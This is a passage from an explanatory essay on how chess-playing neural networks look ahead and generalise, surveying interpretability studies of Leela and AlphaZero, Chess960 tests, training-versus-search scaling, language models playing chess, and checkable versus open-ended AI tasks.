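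In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. To find out what the network relies on, the researchers made a small change elsewhere on the board that spoiled the combination, and ran the network on both versions. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran the network on the original board again but replaced the numbers for a single square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the knight move dropped sharply, the choice must have depended on something stored at that square.

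In the early layers, the square that mattered most was the one the researchers had altered. In the last layers it was the square where the first move lands, as expected, because the network computes a move's probability from the squares the piece leaves and reaches. In the layers between, it was often the square where the player's *next* move would land, h4 in the example. The average effect of replacing that square's numbers in layer 10 would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential of the 61 remaining squares would lower it only to about 37 percent.

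The researchers also traced how this information reaches the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through units called attention heads. Each head has 4,096 weights (64 × 64), which set how much each square draws on every other. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the player's next move back to the square of the first. Setting the weight linking those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, would have lowered a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

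Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the player's next move was a rook move, they blocked the information that the rook heads carried from the rook's landing square, so that the network could not use the consequences of having a rook there. In 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions, this did at least as much damage as the drop from 50 to 18. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little.

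The last method was a probe, a small formula trained to extract information from a network's internal numbers without changing the network. Applied after layer 12, the probe identified the landing square of the player's next move in 92 percent of the puzzles. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right in only 15 percent, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned. A probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information it contains, but the patching experiments suggest that Leela does.

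### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied these methods to longer puzzles and found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh ply, which is the player's fourth move. (Both papers call each ply a "move".) Disturbing the square of the fifth ply lowered the probability of the right first move in most types of puzzle. A probe read the seventh ply's square with low accuracy, though better than on a random network, so the seventh ply seems to be about the limit.

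The effects varied greatly with the type of position. The head in layer 12 responded mainly when the opponent had just captured on the square the player moved to, as happens after a sacrifice. It responded to this pattern both at the start of a line and two or four plies later, which suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different distances rather than relying only on separate tricks. However, one would also expect very good pattern matching to involve a mechanism triggered by particular patterns, and Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish this from planning.

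Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz added 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, and the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the player's second move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line. The network's choice of first move therefore depends on something about the continuations of both moves.

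Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network in finer detail. They approximated the calculation in each layer as a sum of many small components, called features, only a few of which are active on any given square. Many features have meanings that a chess player can check. One marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. The researchers could switch a feature off or copy it to another square and see how the move probabilities changed.

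In the position the researchers studied most closely, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, below the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. Several features carried information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square, and when the researchers pushed these features strongly in the opposite direction, the probability of the checkmate fell to 0.7 percent. The feature for the enemy rook's defence was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied it to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3 percent. The network therefore represented the relevant facts about attack and defence, and they affected its choice in a sensible way.

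The network still failed to prefer a mate in one. The cause was apparently a white pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the right move to 91.7 percent, and switching off only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6 percent. A program that searched one ply would have found the mate with or without the pawn.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's two highest-ranked moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. The average overlap was 7.05 percent, or about 13 shared features, while random sets would share almost none. The overlap was 1.6 percent when the network ranked one move clearly higher and 8.4 percent when the two were close. The network seems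 to process candidate moves in parallel, mostly through separate features.

### Why this is not tree search

A search program examines moves and replies by a fixed procedure and looks further ahead when it has more time. A network with 15 layers applies the same 15 layers to every position, whether checkmate is one ply away or nine. Researchers have found some information inside such networks about which squares a few later moves land on, but they have not found complete future boards or a list of replies. This information doesn't necessarily determine the move the network plays.

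In puzzles like these, a single pass therefore does more than recognition in the strict sense, because the choice depends on particular later moves, but it does much less than explicit search. Programs that play this way can still accurately be called "searchless", as long as the word isn't taken to mean that they never look ahead.

### Solutions that the network drops

A network can contain the right move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They fed the numbers from a middle layer straight to the output stage, skipping the layers in between, to get the moves the network would choose if it stopped there. When they entered each layer's choices in a tournament, the rating was 993 after six layers and only 1,082 after eleven, then rose steeply to 1,670 after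 fourteen and 2,268 after all fifteen.

In some other puzzles, a middle layer chose the right move but the full network chose another. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. About 87 percent involved a sacrifice, and in 77 percent the right move was a check. In 68 percent, the full network chose a quiet move instead. Almost half of the solutions led to checkmate.

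The middle layers play like beginners and tend to favour captures and checks, so they might have found many of these sacrifices by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. They found the same patterns as in solved puzzles, but somewhat weaker. A probe identified the player's next move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 63 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the final step of the last layer. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of them, though it may account for some.

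To find out what displaced the solutions, the researchers scored the moves each layer ranked highest with the hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. They then used positions from ordinary play to work out which change to the network's numbers would reduce its emphasis on the opponent's threats, and applied that change near the end of the network. With this technique, called steering, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

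On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 519 that the normal network had missed and failed 129 that the normal network had solved. Random changes of the same kind helped less. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety stops the network from outputting many correct moves. But the steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than bring out solutions the network already contained. It makes the network play more aggressively, which helps on puzzles. The network in the previous section that trained only on puzzles became better at them but much worse at whole games, so success on puzzles does not show that a steered Leela would be a stronger player.

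The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, in which most sacrifices fail, and not from what the training rewards. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 percent of its simulations went to the right move, so the network would have learned to play it if such positions had come up in training. Experts in the Einstellung experiments also missed a better move because of a habit that usually served them well, but they apparently never found it, whereas the network initially found it before switching to another.

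Even a very small search would correct most of these failures. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

### How much the puzzles can show

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and removed every one that a weaker network could solve or that Leela could not, which left about 22,500, or 2.5 percent. In 83 percent of these, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also chose alterations to the board that would change Leela's move but hardly affect the weaker network.

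These choices make sense for showing that look-ahead exists, but they don't show how often it happens. An ordinary middlegame position may have four reasonable moves and no forced line, and a network might handle it without any look-ahead. All the studies also used versions of Leela, which learned from the results of search.

Maia-3, the network that imitates players of a given rating, uses later layers more when it plays at a higher rating, whether or not the position calls for looking further ahead. The depth of the layers it uses is therefore a poor measure of look-ahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the work shifted later as the rating rose, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer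 in a network of eight layers. The work also shifted later for moves that simply lose a piece, and it shifted no more for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one.

### Shuffled pieces and impossible boards

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to test it on positions unlike those it learned from. The best-known source is Chess960, which Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996 to make understanding count for more than memorised openings. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a Dutch enthusiast had already suggested random starting positions in 1792. In Fischer's version, the pieces behind the pawns start in random order, but the bishops must stand on opposite colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's arrangement must mirror White's. These rules allow 960 starting positions, including the normal one.

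In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a searchless network the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' on the same collection of games, after removing all positions that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones, and allowed it to choose illegal moves.

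| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network plays mostly legal moves even in positions unlike those in ordinary games. The last row comes from artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, more than any game could produce, and nine out of ten moves were legal. In a separate set of puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, the network made only four illegal moves in 1,000. In all four, it moved a piece that had to stay in place to shield the king.

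Good judgement carries over less well, but the table makes the loss look larger than it is. Many first moves in a starting position are about equally good, so choosing a different one from Stockfish is often not a mistake. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves in 89 percent of the Chess960 starting positions, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, because neither player ever moved a pawn by a single square. That leaves only about 12 moves, and a random choice among them would be in the top ten 83 percent of the time. On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the network chose a top-ten move only 14 percent of the time, so its judgement did fail there.

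Whole games are a better test, and Mészáros and colleagues had the network play Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. In normal chess it finished just behind the second-strongest level, but in Chess960 it ranked above only the weakest. Its rating relative to these opponents was about 240 Elo points lower in Chess960. The real loss may be larger, because Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, which made the positions less disordered before the network took over. Human players lose about 200 points outside their usual openings, although that figure comes from a different kind of test.

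On Lichess, however, the network was rated 1571 at Chess960 and 1550 at normal chess. These ratings come from different pools, so they do not show that it played both games equally well. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also can't use some of their memorised patterns in Chess960, while Stockfish searches just as well as in normal chess. Their suggestion about people fits the evidence that human players tie their chunks to particular squares.

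In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues inferred that the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues depends more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. They trained probes on normal chess positions to read six human concepts from the network, such as control of the centre and a securely placed knight. The probes were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had selected and labelled.

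The paper's abstract gives the fall as 10 to 20 percent, but its table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. The drop was largest for knight placement and smallest for control of the centre. Some of it may be a failure of the probes rather than the network, since the Chess960 positions came from a different source and could differ from the training positions in other ways. The study measured whether concepts were readable, which is not the same as how well the network played.

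Both studies found that unfamiliar starting positions noticeably hurt performance, but neither found a collapse in Chess960. They differ mainly in what they count as success. Following the rules on an impossible board is impressive, but it is weak evidence of strategic skill. A modest drop in a probe's accuracy is equally weak evidence of rote memory. The most informative figure is the loss of about 240 points in whole games, which suggests that much of the network's skill is general but a substantial part depends on the usual arrangement of pieces.

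### Putting the network's knowledge into human terms

Researchers may be able to describe chess knowledge that a network has learned but cannot express. McGrath and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. They took more than a hundred concepts that chess players and programmers already use, from having both bishops to king safety, and trained a separate probe for each on up to 100,000 positions. The probes recovered many of the concepts at least partly, and did much better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Most concepts became recoverable after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

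The researchers also fitted a weighted sum of the pieces on the board to AlphaZero's value output, much like the material part of Shannon's formula. As training went on, the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn from books. They came out close to those values in three training runs from different random starts, which partly meets the test that Dreyfus proposed in 1992. But the runs disagreed about the Ruy Lopez opening, where two out of four networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 percent and the other two gave nearly as much to its main rival.

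Probing can find only concepts that people have already defined. For many concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not interpret most of the patterns they found in the later ones. Lomasov and colleagues similarly found human concepts easier to read from the early layers of their network than from the late ones. The later layers may compute which move to play, or they may contain ideas that players have no name for.

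Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players may not know. They compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with lines it rejected, and looked for a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network that was higher throughout the preferred line. Each such sum was a candidate concept. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and discarded the 97.6 percent of candidates that did not help it on new examples. They also dropped 27 percent of the rest, because patterns in human grandmaster games accounted for them just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games did.

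Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
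| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points according to the paper, and their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts tested, the same on three and worse on two.

The study had only four players and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, so Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also point out that the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied equally strange moves that shared no concept would have tested this, but the study had none. The researchers did run such a comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

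One puzzle shows how hard the ideas are to describe. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king's side. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Provoking a weakness and making a sacrifice are both old ideas, but the grandmaster did not see this combination of the two. His score on puzzles based on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

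Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as improving the pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and they doubted that their words captured it. The grandmasters were given no description and learned from examples, as Polanyi's taxonomists did. The grandmasters therefore learned some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but most of it remained tacit.

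## Combining recognition and search in general AI systems

AlphaZero learned chess by alternating between quick judgement and search, starting from little more than the rules. Because of its success, some designers of general AI systems think they should build in less human knowledge and use more computation, while others want to copy its pairing of quick judgement with slow deliberation. Research on human experts has also suggested that a general intelligence may be little more than a very large collection of separate skills.

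### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use ever more computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. A researcher working on a single project has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so adding knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a few years later a program that can use much more of it overtakes one that relies on its designers' knowledge. Built-in knowledge can even be a hindrance, because it makes a program more complicated. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation.

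His examples are chess in 1997, Go about twenty years later, speech recognition and computer vision. An episode in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) supports his argument well. Researchers used to think neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and many students had confirmed this in their master's theses because computers were not yet fast enough. Then in 2013 a simple network running on graphics processors learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Three years later the Go program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one.

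The history of chess is more mixed than Sutton's account. Deep Blue won by massive search, but it also had a lot of hand-written chess knowledge. Stockfish fits his lesson better. Its developers eventually removed their hand-written evaluation because a network worked better. Even AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules, the search procedure and an input shaped like a chessboard. Chessformer's designers went further by fitting their network to the way pieces move, and it outperformed a network that needed far more computation.

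Sutton accepts that modern vision networks keep some built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. His lesson must therefore allow some assumptions, but it gives little guidance on which to keep. A larger difficulty for general AI is that extra computation helps unusually much in games, because the rules provide unlimited practice and a correct result at the end of every game. Without these, a program could run for years without getting feedback on whether it was improving.

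### Fast judgement and slow deliberation

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). AlphaZero resembles a machine version of the pair, with a network that evaluates a position immediately and a search that works through the consequences of possible moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi call it a canonical example of a hybrid within a single artificial system.

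The best argument for this design is that each part makes up for a weakness in the other. The network makes the search practical by picking out a few promising moves, and the search catches many of the network's mistakes. The search also produces the examples from which the network learns, so the fast network gradually takes over work that the slower search used to do.

It is unclear what should serve as the search outside games. AlphaZero's search is reliable because it works on an exact copy of the board, whereas someone deciding whether to change jobs has to guess what each choice would lead to. A long series of guesses can go badly wrong. If nothing corrects the errors, a chain of twenty reasoning steps that are each right 95 percent of the time will be entirely right only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20).

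Recognition and search also overlap. A single pass through Leela's network already uses some information about later moves, and every step of AlphaZero's search relies on the network's quick judgement.

### A collection of separate skills

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) models general intelligence on human experts. He is responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that physicists apply to gravity, electricity and sound. They contrast this with a mere assemblage of calculators, each good at one thing. Kilov replies that most human experts would fail their test. He proposes that an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with no shared principles, would count as general intelligence.

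His evidence is that people are bad at carrying ideas from one field to another. Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrive by different roads. They then asked them how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of the 15 participants who weren't told the story was relevant found the solution. In another, everyone who was told to use the story as a hint found it.

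Experts have similar trouble. Kilov cites research in which neurologists diagnosed heart patients poorly, and surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players found it hardest to adapt. The chess research in earlier sections also fits, since masters owe much of their skill to patterns tied to particular squares and openings.

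One of Kilov's chess examples points the other way. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. He had beaten the same opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but this time he only drew 3–3. Kilov infers that Kasparov's dominance had rested mainly on pattern recognition and rapid calculation. But the computers supplied calculation, and Kasparov said they had cancelled out his advantage in tactics. Ten games are limited evidence, but they suggest that calculation had contributed a great deal to his dominance.

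The main problem for the separate-skills view is that some knowledge transfers. Kilov accepts the inverse square law as an example. Grandmasters who leave their usual openings also drop only to about the level of a master, so they keep most of their skill. A fixed collection of modules could not handle a task that none of them covered, and something would still have to choose the right module for each task. Kilov answers that experts often seem flexible because they have seen so many cases that few are new to them. This may explain much of their competence, but not how anyone gets started in a new field.

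The leading AI models are uneven, as this view would predict. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability but 164 on one for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Ratings can differ much more between games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a rating of 995 in one game and zero in another, in which Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 907. These figures are weak evidence that the skills are separate inside the model. A person can be better at algebra than at essays while using the same memory and reasoning for both, and a rating of zero may reflect a practical failure, such as not completing a move properly.

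### Exchanging training for thinking

Designers of systems that combine recognition and search have to decide how to divide computation between them. Training improves a network's immediate judgement, while search during play improves a particular move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and researchers can make it harder by enlarging the board.

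Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from three by three to nine by nine, and saved 2,800 versions during training. He rated the versions by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games for each pair. Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training added about 500 Elo points. Doubling the training added 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points, which gives an expected score of about 70 percent against a network with half the training.

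He then varied the search on the nine-by-nine board from 1 position per move to 512. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much computation per move. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, the relationship at a given strength is roughly

computation needed per move ∝ (training computation)^(−1.18)

Suppose a program needs 225 units of computation per move to reach a certain strength. With ten times the training it needs 15, and with a hundred times it needs 1. More training can no longer replace search once the search has shrunk to a single position, because the program is then playing directly from the network's immediate output.

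Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training, because search has to improve only one decision, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But training is done once, while search is repeated at every move. Tenfold training adds nine times the original training computation and reduces the search computation needed by fourteen-fifteenths. It therefore lowers the total only if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the original training computation on search over its lifetime. More search is the better choice for a program that will play a few games, and more training for one that will play millions.

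The rate of fifteen to ten comes from one game on one size of board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings also rise predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) warns that results from these small games may not carry over to chess and Go, which have larger boards and many more possible moves. In Braun's chess program, each tenfold increase in search added fewer points than the one before. Designers can expect some trade-off between training and search in other games, but they would have to measure the rate again.

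### How language models resemble a chess program

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. This pass resembles a policy network's choice of move. In both cases, the network receives the text or game so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token or move, without writing out where any of them would lead.

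Written reasoning is more like search than recognition. Many models now write out long working before they answer, and everything they write becomes input for the next step. A model can write down a possible answer, work out its consequences, and go back if it finds a problem. A designer can also have a model make many separate attempts at the same question and keep the best one.

Search is harder to apply to general problems than to chess. A chess program can list the 30 or so legal moves in a position, but nobody can list all the ideas that might come next in an argument. A language model also has to predict what would follow from raising a tax or changing a drug's dose, and may be wrong, whereas the rules of chess determine the exact position after each move. And while a chess game ends in a definite result, two competent readers may disagree about which of two essays is better.

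Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that an ordinary chess program stores the board and the rules exactly, but a language model has to work out from text where the pieces are and how they move. If the model gets the position wrong, it can't reason well about it.

### Language models at the chessboard

In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues reported a rating of 1755 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct against other programs on Lichess. The model received the record of the game and continued it without any written reasoning. The researchers left out GPT-4 because it had struggled in earlier tests to finish a game without making an illegal move.

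In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested newer models, which wrote out long reasoning before each move. Each model played 32 games against chess programs whose strength the researchers had calibrated to the Lichess rating scale.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a model built for chess | 2697 |
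| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

The general models have improved by a few hundred points since GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, though the comparison is rough because the opponents were different. The gap between Gemini and Sol could easily be luck, since the researchers played so few games because a single game with Sol often cost more than $15. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which may well be stronger.

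Other ratings from 2026 look much lower. *Game Arena* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro 1325 and GPT-5.2 933, but these come from a separate pool in which language models play only each other. The 392-point difference means Gemini should score about 91 percent against GPT-5.2. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat a program that imitates amateurs rated 1100, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Older models and shorter reasoning probably explain much of the gap between that result and Gemini's 2201 rating.

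Illegal moves show more clearly what these models lack. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on 500 well-known positions from master games, 500 positions reached by 20 random plies, and 500 boards with the pieces scattered at random. The table gives the share of illegal moves for two models that did little or no written reasoning.

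| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After 20 random plies | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Scattered pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in all three rows, so a player who had learned them properly should not break them so much more often on a strange board. Pleiss and colleagues also counted badly written moves as illegal, and these make up nearly half of Claude's illegal moves, but the same pattern appeared with a second notation. Not all neural networks have this weakness to the same degree. The small chess network that Mészáros and colleagues tested played mostly legal moves even on impossible boards.

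When GPT-5 reasoned in writing at moderate length, its average loss per move fell by 77 percent in well-known positions, from about 0.5 pawns to 0.1, and by 65 percent on scattered boards, from about 8.5 pawns to 3.0. An illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised, because each thousand tokens brought a much smaller percentage improvement on scattered boards. But GPT-5 wrote about five times as many tokens on those boards, which accounts for most of the difference. Reasoning seems to take more tokens in unfamiliar positions and still leave serious errors, but also to help a lot where recognition fails.

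In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, rather than calculating like Stockfish. Kelly is right that they don't use brute force, but GPT-5's improvement suggests that they also do something closer to calculation when they have room to write.

However, a model can evidently write something that looks like analysis without choosing a better move. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) reports that prompts asking for calculation made models' answers much longer but did not consistently make their moves more accurate or more often legal. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, which, unlike GPT-5, does not reason at length before answering.

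### Searching in words

Researchers have also given language models a more deliberate search. In external search, an ordinary program keeps the tree and uses the model to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions. In internal search, the model writes out the tree as text. Schultz and colleagues tried both methods on chess and other board games in 2025, and each made their model play better.

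Bhaskar and colleagues used a search in words to train QUEEN. They first connected a small general language model to Leela's chess network, so that the model could use what the network computes about each square. They trained the connection with questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stand on a certain file, or which would defend a square after several more moves. After a first round of training on explanations, QUEEN's rating was 1782, but versions without Leela's network or without the questions reached only 514.

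QUEEN then improved through a cycle like AlphaZero's, but with written explanations instead of numbers. For each position, the model wrote an explanation and named three promising moves. It then explained the position each move would lead to. Another language model combined these three explanations into a new account of the original position, including why one move was best and what was wrong with the others. Training on these accounts taught QUEEN to produce the better explanations directly. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, with one setback.

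The researchers used Stockfish throughout the process. It supplied a better move when all three of QUEEN's were mistakes, and they used its scores to discard any new explanation that recommended a worse line than the old one. But Stockfish can only check moves, not what an explanation says about them. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5 for their use of chess ideas, QUEEN scored 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and Sol itself 3.61. Sol may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that false statements about patterns can survive from one round of training to the next. QUEEN's moves became nearly as good as a median grandmaster's, but its explanations, which were checked less strictly, remained less reliable than those of much weaker players.

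### What a dependable check adds

Producing many unreliable attempts is worthwhile when the answers can be checked. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and makes 500 independent attempts. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent. A perfect check would find a correct answer if there was one, so the model would almost certainly solve the problem. Without a check, picking an attempt at random would still give only a 1 percent chance of a correct answer.

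Even a slightly unreliable check can let through more wrong answers than right ones. On average, five of the 500 attempts are right and 495 are wrong. A check that passes every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones will let through about 25 wrong answers along with the five right ones, so only one in six accepted answers is correct. More attempts would not improve that proportion.

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually dependably. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step in a formal proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution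 in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent if all of them ran the whole time. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, also in a form that Lean can check, that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, open since the late 1970s, asks whether certain quantities are too hard to compute with any reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported both proofs on his blog.

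A search that uses a proof checker still needs judgement. The checker can't assess whether half a proof is promising, just as a program that recognised only checkmate would be no help in the opening, so the agents still had to choose which ideas to pursue. Mathematicians also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, since the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But once the statement is right, the checker will reject any wrong proof, however confidently an agent presents it, so a search can safely use thousands of agents that are often wrong.

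A reliable score also helps in training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a small language model that learned a simple board game from rewards for single moves that a program could check. Before this training, the model forfeited 121 of its 160 games by making an illegal or unreadable move. Afterwards, it forfeited none of 154 and chose the best possible move 77 percent of the time in the games it completed.

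### Tasks without a reliable score

Many important tasks have no answer that a computer can check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The way companies train models is a good reason to expect such a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

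METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has evidence on both kinds of task. It measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. In the original results, this length doubled every four months, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

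In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar result at the research group Epoch AI. Six models, including two of the strongest available, attempted tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence against the idea that progress depends entirely on having an automatic check. This does not refute the claim of a growing gap, because models could be improving faster on tasks that can be checked automatically. The failures also do not show that open-ended ability is not improving. If each new model designs better tests than the last but none is yet good enough to use, the count of useful tests will stay at zero. To find out whether the gap is growing, researchers would need to measure both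 kinds of task on a common scale, which is hardest to make for tasks that are hard to score.

One approach is to train another model to evaluate open-ended work, as a value network evaluates unfinished games. AlphaZero's value network could learn from the results of millions of games within hours, but a model that evaluates research proposals would have far fewer results to learn from, and each might take years to arrive.

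## Does general intelligence need a body?

Many of the tasks that AI models still do badly cannot be scored reliably, and one long-standing explanation for the poor performance is that machines have no sense of what matters. Hubert Dreyfus accepted that a being without a human body could master chess, but he thought general intelligence required a body, a childhood and a culture.

### Knowing what matters

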